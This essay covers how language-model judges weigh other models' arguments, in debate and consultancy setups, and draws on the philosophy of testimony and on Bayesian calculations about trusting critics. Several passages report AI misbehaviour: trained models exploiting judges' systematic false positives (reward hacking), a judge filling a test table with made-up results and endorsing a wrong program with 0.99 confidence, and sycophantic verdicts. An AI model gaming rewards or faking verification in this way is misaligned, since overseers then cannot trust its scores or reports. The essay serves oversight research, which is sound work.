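# Testimony and verification in language model judges: when a judge takes another model's word and how to make it check

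## What a judge model does with another model's argument

A judge is a language model that gives a verdict or a score on another model's answer or argument, usually after some reasoning. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes the judge as a function. It takes a prompt containing the item to be judged, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer, which the evaluator already considers correct. It returns a score, label or ranking, often with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Evaluators use judges because a short program can check whether two numbers match but not whether a paragraph answers a question, and the human experts who can tell are slow and expensive.

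Much of what a judge reads comes from the model it is judging, which gives an answer and often an argument that the answer is right. The judge can check that argument against the task or accept it without checking.

### What judges are for

Many benchmarks need a judge to mark answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks language models, lists the nine tests behind its main index in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and several of them use a model as a judge. In GDP.pdf, the judge marks free-form answers about long documents against a rubric. In FrontierCode 2.0, changes to software are assessed by both a judge with a rubric and an ordinary test suite. In HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, the judge decides only whether an answer is equivalent to the reference answer.

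In training, the judge's verdict is used as a reward. The model being trained writes answers, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and developers use it where no program can do the scoring, as with creative writing or the design of experiments.

Judges also oversee models stronger than themselves. Scalable oversight is the general problem of getting reliable supervision when the supervisor knows less than the system it supervises. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) set up five pairs of a weaker judge and a stronger model for programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In one pair, Gemini 3 Flash judged puzzle answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge solved 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, while the model it judged solved 62.5%.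 A judge in that position cannot count on solving the problem itself and comparing answers.

Most experiments on how judges treat arguments tested models from 2025 and early 2026. The strongest public models of December 2026 are, in order, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026; *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

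### What a judge sees

The proposer is the model whose answer the judge evaluates. A critic is a second model that agrees or disagrees with that answer and gives reasons. In a consultancy the judge hears only the proposer's side, while in a debate it also hears at least one other model that may object. Elasky and colleagues ran a short and a full version of each format, and the judge could always see the task itself.

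| Format | What the judge sees besides the task |
|---|---|
| Opening-only consultancy | The proposer's answer |
| Consultancy | The answer and the proposer's defence of it |
| Opening-only debate | The answer and the critic's first verdict, with reasons |
| Debate | The answer, the critic's verdict and later speeches from both |

In Elasky and colleagues' version of debate, the critic reads the answer before deciding whether to agree, and the proposer does not have to argue for an answer it would not have given. In some earlier experiments, researchers assigned each side a position to defend. Letting models choose their positions makes consultancy a fairer point of comparison, since forcing the consultant to defend a false answer would put that format at a disadvantage.

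A judge that has a reference answer compares the proposed answer with it and has much less need for anyone's argument. A judge may also receive scores from other judges, or records such as test output or a log of an agent's actions. Output that comes straight from the test program is evidence about the code, but the proposer's statement that the tests passed is only a claim, even under a heading like "Test results".

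### One wrong program, three judges

Suppose a program is meant to print the largest number in a list. It stores the largest number found so far, starting with 0, and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. It correctly prints 9 for the list 3, 9, 4, but for −5, −2 it prints 0 instead of −2. The program's author, here the proposer, claims that it works on every list. A critic replies that it fails when all the numbers are negative.

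One judge traces the code on the list −5, −2. The running best starts at 0 and neither number is larger, so the program prints 0. This judge marks the program incorrect.

Another judge reaches the correct verdict but paraphrases the author's claim, writing that the program "tracks the maximum throughout and therefore handles any list".

The last judge notes that the two parties differ over negative numbers, finds something in both positions, and awards five out of ten.

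Testimony is an assertion that someone accepts, wholly or partly, because another party made it. The judge that restated the author's claim accepted the author's testimony wholly. The judge that settled on five out of ten accepted half of each side's testimony, and its score fits neither account, since the critic said the program was broken and the author said nothing was wrong with it. Only the judge that followed the code did any verification, which is work by the judge that could have shown the assertion to be false. If the author had started the running best at the first number in the list, the same few steps would have given −2 and shown that the program was right, but following them would still have been verification.

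Deference means letting another's assertion settle the verdict without verifying it. It can lead to right or wrong verdicts. A judge that marks a faulty program incorrect by copying a critic's objection has still deferred, even though its verdict is right. An auditor therefore can't tell from a high score on a labelled test set alone whether the judge checks claims or happens to follow a good critic. Deference is not always a mistake. People rely on it daily, and philosophers have long disputed when another's word is reason enough to believe something.

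Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a stated view because of who holds it or wants it to be true. Suppose the prompt now adds that the program is the user's own work and that the user hopes it is finished. The code is unchanged, so a verdict that moves towards "correct" is sycophantic. A judge may also defer for other reasons, repeating the author's claim because it cannot trace the code reliably or because the claim reads as if the checking has already been done.

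Real transcripts are messier than the example. Elasky and colleagues reproduce one about a contest problem called Blocked Points. The proposer's program printed 4 for the input 0, but the correct output was 1, and the critic named that input. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of test cases. In the row for 0, it wrote that the program prints 1 because of a special case, which the code does not contain. It then endorsed the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. The table looked like verification, but the judge had not traced the code to fill in that row.

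### Counting a judge's errors

A judge that labels answers "correct" or "incorrect" can make two kinds of error. It gives a false positive when it endorses a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a correct one.

For endorsements, precision is the share of endorsed answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge endorsed. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. F1 for rejections uses the same formula, with precision as the share of rejected answers that are wrong and recall as the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores.

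A judge that endorses all of 100 answers, 60 of which are right, has an accuracy of 0.60, the same as the proposer's success rate. For correct answers, its precision is 60/100 and its recall is 60/60, so F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.75. It catches none of the 40 wrong answers, so its F1 for incorrect answers is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, so the judge's failure to catch wrong answers lowers it to 0.375.

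| Judge, on 60 right and 40 wrong answers | Right answers endorsed | Wrong answers endorsed | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses everything | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Endorses half, at random | 30 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 50 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

One weakness of macro-F1 is that the random judge outscores the judge that endorses everything, merely because its verdicts are more balanced. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the same authors' later account of these experiments, with mathematics added. A reader commented there that consultancy makes judges endorse answers more often, so macro-F1 might favour debate even if neither format helped anyone judge. In reply, the authors calculated what random guessers would score if they endorsed answers as often as the real judges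 did. On one programming pair, the guessers scored 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about one point, while the real judges differed by 14 points. The authors also used Youden's J, the share of right answers endorsed minus the share of wrong answers endorsed, which is zero for anyone guessing at random. Their reply answers the objection for that pair, but it would still be wise to report J alongside a judge's macro-F1.

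A judge can be right most of the time and still endorse most of the wrong answers it sees. In the same programming pair, Qwen3.5-35B judged the stronger Qwen3.5-122B after hearing only its side, and 80.5% of the verdicts were right. False positives made up 16.0% of all verdicts, but only about 26% of the programs were wrong, so the judge endorsed roughly six in ten of the wrong programs. People call both 16% and 60% "false positive rates". In their tables of judge errors, Elasky and colleagues divide false positives by all verdicts, while the usual statistical definition divides them by the number of wrong answers, so rates from two studies can be compared only when they use the same base.

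### When verdicts become rewards

A false positive inflates the score on a benchmark, but in training the model learns from it. Elasky and colleagues say that rewarding a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) state this more exactly in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards. Suppose an answer gets a reward of 1 if the judge endorses it and 0 if the judge rejects it. The average reward for a right answer is then the share of right answers that the judge endorses, and the average reward for a wrong answer is the share of wrong answers that it endorses. J is the first share minus the second. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers to one problem and compares each reward with the group's average, so the model learns from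 J. If a judge endorses everything, every answer gets the same reward and the model learns nothing.

J weights false positives and false negatives equally, though their effects differ somewhat even when the errors are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this on code generation with artificial errors. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 with clean rewards. With J held at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives. This modest gap would hardly justify singling out false positives.

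The stronger reason is that a model in training can learn to produce them. Egashira and colleagues, whose experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, planted a flaw in the rewards for arithmetic problems, so that any answer containing a particular word earned the reward. The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when the rewards were clean. When a planted flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Training can teach a model to exploit a dependable error in the rewards, but not random ones.

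Language model judges are vulnerable here because they tend to err by endorsing wrong answers. One judge in the review, marking mathematics problems, endorsed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A reward model called AceMath-7B-RM was an exception, endorsing only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of right ones. A high rate of false positives does not prove that a model will find a way to trigger them, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Siegel, Jaques and Shah, 2026) reports a case where this happened with an ordinary judge. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trained on mathematics with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge, learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors. This happened faster with an even weaker judge.

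Papers disagree about how far a developer should go to avoid false positives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) recommends putting precision first. Its experiments show that training can tolerate a fair amount of noise. With up to 15% of rewards flipped for whole groups of answers, the best result stayed within two points of the clean run. But the flips affected both right and wrong answers, so they cannot show that precision matters more than recall. *Rate or Fate?* favours maximising J. Precision alone is a poor target, because a judge that accepted one right answer in a thousand and rejected all the rest would have perfect precision, yet a model in training would learn almost nothing from it.

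## When it is reasonable to take another's word

People learned most of what they know about history, medicine or distant places from others, and they have checked very little of it. Philosophers disagree about what entitles people to believe what they are told. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs reasons of her own to trust a speaker. Anti-reductionists hold that she may believe what she hears unless something counts against it. A third group emphasizes the responsibility that speakers take on when they tell someone something. A judge faces the same question when a proposer writes that its program works on every list. It can trust the proposer by default and watch for reasons to doubt the claim, or it can first ask what reason it has to trust the proposer on this point.

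### Whether trust needs evidence

Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748) treats testimony as ordinary evidence from experience. People believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and they give no weight to a known liar. The strength of a belief should follow the record. A hearer should be doubtful when a hundred cases support a claim and fifty contradict it, but fairly confident when only one does. Hume thought she should be less confident if, among other signs, witnesses contradict each other, gain from being believed, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. Unlikely claims need better witnesses. When someone reports that a dead man came back to life, Hume asks whether the event or the witness being wrong would be stranger, and rejects the stranger of the two.

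Coady's *Testimony* (1992) contains the best-known reply to the view that experience justifies trust in testimony. No one has checked more than a few reports against the facts, so no one's own observations could justify trusting testimony in general. Humanity's combined experience is much larger, but each person knows about it only through other people's reports. Using it to justify trust in testimony therefore assumes that testimony can be trusted.

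Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, keeps Hume's demand for evidence but does not try to justify testimony as a whole. She agrees that this is hopeless, since children acquire their language and much of their picture of the world by simply trusting adults. She requires evidence only about the particular speaker and statement, which she thinks a hearer can often get. A speaker is trustworthy about a statement if she is sincere and competent, where competence means that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. One source of evidence is a record of the speaker's past statements that the hearer has confirmed by other means. Fricker prefers an understanding of the speaker to a count of confirmed statements, because people who are unreliable about most things can still be right about what they had for breakfast, and reliable people can be wrong about tricky subjects.

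This does not require an investigation before every conversation. The hearer may assume the speaker is sincere while staying alert for signs of deceit, and she may assume competence on everyday matters such as the speaker's own name. On subjects that people often get wrong, she needs specific reasons to think this speaker is competent. Contest programming is surely one of those subjects.

*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) argues from the psychology of lie detection that hearers who monitor speakers do no better than hearers who trust blindly. This weakens Fricker's suggestion that a liar's manner usually reveals the lie. It has less effect on her requirement that speakers be competent, because a hearer judges competence from the speaker's knowledge, circumstances and past accuracy, and hardly at all from tone of voice.

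Anti-reductionists start from the fact that people trust others before they learn to distrust them. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764), Reid described a natural disposition to believe what others say, the "principle of credulity", which is unlimited in children until they encounter deceit. Nobody can show that a mental faculty is reliable without using some faculty. Reid thought it arbitrary to trust reasoning without proof while demanding proof that perception is reliable, and an anti-reductionist can extend the point to trust in other people. The extension is open to doubt because speakers, unlike eyes, can choose to deceive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a speaker's bare word seems a very weak basis for belief, given that speakers can lie and make mistakes.

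Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993), whose argument Graham reconstructs in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016), offers a more ambitious defence of default trust. Burge holds that a person may accept what someone presents as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason not to. He argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because producing one requires a being that forms beliefs and acts for reasons. A rational source is a sign of truth, because such a being has mostly true beliefs. An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of truth, and the hearer can rely on it without first studying speakers.

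An obvious objection is that lying can be rational. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar goes against reason in that respect, even when the lie serves the liar's interests, so a hearer may presume that a rational speaker is not lying. Graham accepts Burge's principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason, because a thing can have a function and fail at it most of the time. A rabbit's alarm response, for example, exists to detect danger but may go off more often when there is none. Even if reason has the function of presenting the truth, only observation can show how often speakers tell it.

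Burge also compares testimony with memory, which keeps a belief without adding support to it. As Malmgren (2006) explains, when all goes well, the recipient ends up with the kind of warrant the source had. A judge that accepts a proposer's lucky guess therefore has only a guess, however confidently the proposer stated it.

For a judge, the two camps differ less than they appear to. Defenders of default trust allow stronger reasons to override it, and a judge usually has such a reason. In one of Elasky and colleagues' programming pairs, about 26% of the stronger model's programs were wrong. Fricker's rule is that if a significant share of some kind of thing lacks a property, nobody should ascribe that property to an item merely because it belongs to the kind. A judge that presumes an answer is right also assumes what it was asked to find out.

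### Giving one's word

Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, argues that the debate about evidence overlooks the difference between believing a speaker and believing a statement. If a detective learns that someone planted a footprint for her to find, the footprint loses its value as evidence. But a hearer loses nothing by learning that a speaker wants her to believe something, since that is part of telling someone something. Moran concludes that the speaker gives the hearer a different kind of reason to believe, by freely assuring her that something is true and taking responsibility for its truth.

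Moran's account explains why people feel wronged when a friend disbelieves them, and why they go back to complain after following bad directions. It is less clear that it explains why a belief based on someone's word is likely to be true. Putriningrum, in *The Importance of Sincerity*, objects that assurance is weak support by itself, because a hearer cannot be certain that the speaker is committed to her words. Defenders of Moran's view can answer that whether an assurance is a good reason for belief depends on background conditions. But those conditions include the speaker's reliability, so the hearer is again looking for evidence.

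A model's "I have verified that this works" is worded as an assurance, but the model will not lose a friend or a job if the program fails. Developers can penalise false claims in training, which may well make such assurances more accurate. The effect of that training would then give a judge ordinary evidence for trusting them.

### Relying on someone who knows more

Sometimes a hearer cannot assess the reasons for a claim at all. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) uses the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work. Hardwig argues that a layperson who has good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a claim also has good reason to believe it, even if the layperson cannot understand the expert's reasons. He concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational.

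The visual puzzles in Elasky and colleagues' experiments show what he means. The weaker judge would have rejected many right answers if it had thrown them out whenever they differed from its own. But the stronger model was wrong on more than a third of the puzzles. Authority is relative, so a model can know far more than its judge and still be a poor guide on any particular answer.

Deciding whom to trust is harder when two experts disagree. Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use to choose between them, and each has a rough counterpart for a judge.

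| Evidence for the novice | Counterpart for a judge | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments and replies | Speeches from the proposer and the critic | A fluent speaker can seem to win while being wrong |
| Agreement from other experts | Verdicts from further critics | The others may be repeating one source |
| Assessments of the experts, including credentials | Benchmark rankings | A high rank may come from other kinds of task |
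| The experts' interests and biases | Facts about what training rewarded | Some biases leave no visible trace |
| Past record | Results on similar answers of known correctness | The record may belong to easier tasks or an older version |

Goldman puts most hope in an expert's past record. A novice can assess some of that record even without expertise, because some expert claims become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse, but anyone who looks up at the right moment can see whether it happens. Similarly, a judge that could not have written a program may still be able to compare its output with the correct one.

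Goldman's argument about numbers applies when several critics agree. Suppose a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds no support to his claim, because they would have agreed whether he was right or wrong. A second person's agreement is evidence only to the extent that they are more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman allows the second person to be influenced by the first. A follower who would have noticed some of the guru's mistakes and disagreed still adds some support.

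Zagzebski argues that once a novice has found an authority, she should replace her own opinion with the authority's. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main argument for this, which is based on track records. If the authority is right more often than the novice, mixing in her own reasons can only make the result less accurate. Lackey and others prefer a total-evidence view, on which the novice gives the authority's word heavy weight but considers it alongside her other evidence. Lackey objects that people who replace their own reasons can't get free of a corrupt community, because they have given up the means of noticing that its authorities are wrong. Authorities can also overlook something that a novice knows.

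Lange applies the total-evidence view to AI systems. A user should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if the system shows systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise the user defers, which makes the rule closer to replacement with exceptions than its name suggests. In a debate, an objection from a good critic counts as disagreement between comparable authorities, so under this rule the judge would stop deferring to the proposer but would have no guidance on what to conclude.

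### Vigilance towards the source and the claim

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber and colleagues take a psychological approach to trust, asking how people avoid being misled so often that listening stops being worthwhile. They argue that people have capacities for guarding against misinformation. Vigilance towards the source means checking whether the speaker is competent and well disposed, and vigilance towards the content means checking whether the claim fits what the listener already believes. When it doesn't fit, she can reject the claim or revise her beliefs, depending on how much she trusts the speaker and how sure she was before.

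The author's strong record on similar problems is a reason to expect the program for finding the largest number in a list to work, but it doesn't reveal the actual fault, which is the starting value of 0. A quick look at the content may also miss the fault, because "tracks the maximum throughout" fits everything the judge knows about such programs. Content vigilance ranges from noticing that a sentence sounds odd to full verification, such as working through the code.

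A speaker who gives reasons can persuade a hearer who does not trust her. If a critic says only that a program is broken, the judge has to decide whether to trust the critic. If the critic adds that the program fails on the list −5, −2, the judge can trace the code on that list and check the claim without trusting the critic. The proposer's claim that the program works on every list is harder to check without trusting the proposer, because no single list can establish it.

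### Whether a model's output is testimony

Philosophical definitions of testimony that depend on a speaker's mental states are hard to apply to machines. Fricker's notion of trustworthiness, for example, requires sincerity, and a speaker is sincere only if she believes what she asserts. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google DeepMind paper, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) report that scholars still dispute whether AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative intentions as people do. They set the dispute aside and focus on what the systems do. Their criteria for trust are demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour, all of which should be open to verification.

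Burge's argument extends more easily to machines because it covers any rational source, human or not. He later extended his account of testimony to computer-aided work (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Tyler Burge*). The account applies to language models only if their intelligible text is still a sign of reason. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, say that it is not. They describe text generation as a random walk over a graph of words and word fragments, with learned probabilities for each step. True and false continuations come from the same distribution, so in their view the output is true only when the probabilities happen to match the facts or an outside mechanism constrains it.

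The description in this argument fits any system that writes one fragment at a time and chooses each by probability, including one that traces a program correctly before each choice. The argument therefore can't establish how often such a system is right, because that requires measurement.

Fricker's own paper suggests how a sceptic might proceed. She excludes from testimony anything a listener learns by treating speakers as a barometer, matching the sounds they make with the state of the world without regarding them as agents. An operator can treat a critic this way by counting how often it objects to wrong answers and to right ones, which doesn't require the critic to be sincere or to have beliefs. Lange reaches a similar view by tying epistemic authority to reliability and a superior epistemic position, which a system might have without beliefs. He also thinks that few current systems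 meet the requirements for justified deference, though some medical imaging tools that have been rigorously validated in a narrow domain come close.

Lange also worries that AI systems lack the signs that help people notice when an expert is failing, such as hesitation and self-doubt. Language models do write hesitant sentences and can state their confidence, but they may express no less confidence when they are wrong. The judge in the Blocked Points transcript, for example, was almost certain of its wrong verdict.

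### What a judge can know about another model

A track record is the easiest of these conditions for an operator to meet. With a few hundred answers of known correctness, an operator can count a critic's errors far more exactly than most people could count a friend's. The judge itself usually receives one prompt and retains no earlier verdicts, so it has no record to use unless the operator puts the figures in the prompt or combines the verdicts outside the model. The record also has to come from similar tasks and the same version of the model, which is a problem especially during training. Siegel and colleagues' model learned to exploit its judge's errors during training, so figures collected at the start would not have described it by the end.

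Sincerity is harder to assess because a judge reading text has no face or voice to go on, and an authoritative style can sway it without being good evidence. But the judge can ask, as Hume did of witnesses, whether the proposer has an interest in what it asserts. If training rewards the proposer for winning endorsements, it gives the proposer a constant incentive to sound right, whether or not anything in the proposer amounts to an intention to deceive. The judge should therefore give little weight to the proposer's praise of its own answer, and more to an admission that part of the answer is unfinished.

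The format of a debate also affects what a judge can learn from a critic's objection. A critic assigned to object will object to every answer, so only the content of its objection can help the judge. In Elasky and colleagues' version, the critic chooses its verdict, so the choice itself is informative.

Critics' judgments can easily lose their independence without anyone noticing. The critic in those experiments read the proposer's answer before deciding, so its agreement might itself have been deference. Additional critics may read each other's verdicts, or make the same mistake even if they don't, because different models' errors are correlated. An operator can run critics separately to stop them from reading each other's verdicts, but this doesn't prevent shared mistakes.

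### How far an objection should move a judge

Suppose a proposer's answers to some kind of problem are right with probability 0.7, and a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. The critic objects to 35 of the right ones and 240 of the wrong ones, so an answer it objects to is right with probability 35/275, or about 0.13. The critic agrees with the other 665 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so an answer it agrees with is right with probability 665/725, or about 0.92.

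The same calculation is shorter in odds, meaning the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after an objection = odds before × (share of right answers objected to ÷ share of wrong answers objected to)

Here the odds are 7/3 × 0.05/0.80, or about 0.146, which is again a probability of about 0.13. Bayes' rule separates how good the source is from how likely the claim was on other evidence, as Fricker also wants to do.

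A judge that copied this critic's verdicts would be right on 905 of the 1,000 answers without checking any of them. Its Youden's J would be 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Given these figures, deference is quite reasonable, and a judge that could not do better on its own should defer.

The result depends on how good the proposer is. If 95% of its answers are right, an answer the same critic objects to still has a 0.54 probability of being right. The critic is no worse than before, but with so many right answers, its occasional false alarms now outnumber the errors it catches. The judge is making Hume's comparison with numbers, weighing whether a wrong answer from this proposer is more surprising than a mistaken objection from this critic.

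How much an objection lowers the probability that an answer is right depends even more on the critic's rate of false alarms. If the critic objects to 20% of right answers instead of 5%, an objection to an answer from the original proposer lowers that probability only to 0.37. If it objects to more than about 34% of right answers, an answer is still more likely right than wrong after an objection. If it objects to every answer, the probability stays at 0.7.

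Judges seldom know these rates. Suppose a judge thinks the critic is equally likely to be the good one described above or one that objects to half of all answers at random. The judge should average the two critics' rates, which gives objections to 65% of wrong answers and 27.5% of right ones. An objection now lowers the probability that the answer is right from 0.7 to about 0.50, and agreement raises it to about 0.83. A single objection also lowers the probability that the critic is the good one from 0.5 to about 0.35, because the good critic objects to 27.5% of all answers and the random one to 50%.

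Measuring the rates helps, but estimates from small samples are imprecise. If a critic objects to one of 20 right answers, its estimated rate of objecting to right answers is 5%, with a standard 95% interval from about 0.1% to 25%. Even if the judge knew that the critic catches 80% of wrong answers, the probability that an answer is right after an objection could be anywhere from below 0.01 to about 0.42. Rejecting the answer is the better choice across that whole range, but how much a check would be worth varies greatly within it.

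If a second critic has the same error rates as the first and works independently, objections from both reduce the probability to about 0.01. The second objection changes nothing if that critic copies the first. The table includes a critic that copies half the time and otherwise works independently.

| Second critic | Probability right after two objections | Probability right after two agreements |
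|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Copies half the time | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Always copies | 0.13 | 0.92 |

A judge that mistakes a copy for an independent opinion will estimate that a right answer survives two objections about once in a hundred cases, when the true figure is about one in eight. Two critics are independent in this calculation if, among right answers and among wrong answers taken separately, one critic's verdict does not help predict the other's. Two models that misread an ambiguous problem in the same way are not independent, even if neither has seen the other's work.

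The example also bears on the dispute between replacement and total evidence. Suppose the judge also has a weak check of its own, which rejects 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, and whose mistakes are independent of the critic's. Alone, the judge would be right 67% of the time, against 90.5% for the critic. If it tossed a coin to decide whose verdict to follow, it would be right about 79% of the time, which is the loss that supporters of replacement warn about. But a judge that weighed the two correctly would be as accurate as the critic. When the critic objects and the judge's own check finds no fault, the answer is right with probability 0.20. When the critic agrees and the check finds a fault, the answer is right with probability 0.85. The judge would therefore follow the critic's verdict in both cases, and its own check would change only its confidence.

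The two views give different results when the judge has a better check. Suppose the judge can run a test that passes 95% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones. If the critic objects to an answer but it passes the test, the answer is right with probability 0.73, and the judge should endorse it. Replacement would forbid that, at least while the judge still treats the critic as the authority. A judge that overrates its own checking would do better to accept the replacement rule, because otherwise it would overrule the critic in cases like the earlier one, where its check was too weak to justify doing so.

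## Estimating whether the judge could check the answer itself

Telling a judge to check an answer helps only if the judge has some way to find out that the answer is wrong. The judge might solve the problem itself and compare results, test one consequence of the answer, or consult a document. An operator can estimate how useful each method is before relying on the judge.

### A judge that has to solve the problem

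Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge that has no reference answer, rubric or outside evidence. They argue that such a judge must in effect solve the problem in order to grade an answer to it. The model makes three assumptions:

- The judge works out its own answer, independently of the proposer's, and is right with probability c.
- If the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to have arrived at any of the wrong answers. With k possible answers, there are k − 1 of these.
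- The judge endorses the proposer's answer if it matches its own and rejects it otherwise.

The judge then endorses a right answer whenever it has solved the problem, which happens with probability c. It endorses a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. This happens with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1), because the judge must be wrong, with probability 1 − c, and must have chosen the same one of the k − 1 wrong answers.

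Chen and colleagues measure judges by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If someone draws one right and one wrong answer at random, AUC is the probability that the judge scores the right one higher, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. For a judge that only endorses or rejects, AUC equals ½(1 + share of right answers endorsed − share of wrong answers endorsed), which is a half plus half of Youden's J. Putting in the two probabilities gives

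AUC = ½(1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)) = 1/2 + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1))

Suppose a judge solves 60% of four-option questions and endorses an answer when it matches its own. It endorses 60% of right answers and 0.4/3, or about 13%, of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.13)/2, or about 0.73. If its accuracy falls to the 25% expected from guessing, the AUC falls to 0.5. With only two options, any two mistakes coincide, so a judge that is right 60% of the time has an AUC of 0.60. Its AUC approaches 0.80 with free text, because two independent mistakes almost never coincide.

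The independence assumption is the doubtful one, because models learn from much the same text. Chen and colleagues therefore also give a version with a single rate for shared errors, ρ, which is the share of the proposer's wrong answers that the judge arrives at as well:

AUC = ½(1 + c − ρ)

If the judge in the example shares 40% of the proposer's wrong answers, its AUC drops from 0.73 to 0.60. If it shares 60%, the AUC is 0.50. It then endorses six in ten right answers and six in ten wrong ones, so its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right, even though it solves far more questions than it would by guessing.

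A shared-error rate of 60% is possible only if the judge does worse than usual on the questions the proposer gets wrong. If it still solved 60% of those, it could repeat at most 40% of the wrong answers. In this version, c must therefore be the judge's accuracy on questions the proposer got right, not its accuracy over all questions.

### How well the model fits real judges

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on answers from Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. An optimizer was rewriting Haiku's instructions and keeping the revisions that scored better against known answers. The judges also scored Haiku's answers, but their scores did not affect which revisions the optimizer kept. Since shared errors and noise both lower the AUC, the formula gives an upper bound.

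| Task | Judge | Share solved alone | AUC ceiling | AUC observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Claude Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Claude Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Claude Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science), four options | Claude Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
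| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science), four options | Claude Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

The ceiling held in four of the five cases, but in one of them it was a poor indicator of how good the judge was. On factual questions, Haiku solved more than Sonnet but judged worse. Haiku was judging its own answers, so shared errors are a likely reason.

In the last row, the judge scored above its ceiling. Chen and colleagues suggest that pooling different questions may have inflated the observed figure. Hard questions attract more wrong answers, so a judge can score above chance by giving low marks to answers to any question that looks hard, without telling right from wrong on any single question. Comparing only right and wrong answers to the same question removes this effect. On factual questions, this lowered Sonnet's AUC from 0.855 to 0.735, but it couldn't be done on GPQA-Diamond, which had only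 one answer per question. Reading a worked answer may also help a judge solve the problem, in which case its score when working alone understates c. Chen and colleagues write that a c of 0.66 would account for Haiku's result, but their formula requires about 0.69.

Four judges from other developers showed the same broad pattern. Their AUCs were 0.31 to 0.57 on research mathematics, where they solved 8% to 21% of the problems, and 0.67 to 0.80 on factual questions, where they solved 33% to 80%. Two of the small judges exceeded their ceilings on factual questions, but these were pooled figures, and both would fall below the ceiling if pooling inflated them as much as it inflated Sonnet's.

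A benchmark score is a poor substitute for measuring c. Sonnet scored 0.840 on GPQA-Diamond when Chen and colleagues excluded questions on which it reached its length limit before answering, but only 0.626 when they counted those as failures. On a similar set of newer questions, which Sonnet was less likely to have seen in training, it scored 0.547.

Other work supports the idea that a judge relies on its own solution. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question and then use that answer as a reference. They became better at spotting wrong answers to questions they had solved, but worse at judging answers to questions they had got wrong, where they could mark down correct answers that differed from their own. When *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, many judges still relied on what they already believed instead of the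 reference. A judge that does this would also ignore a correct reference whenever its own belief was wrong.

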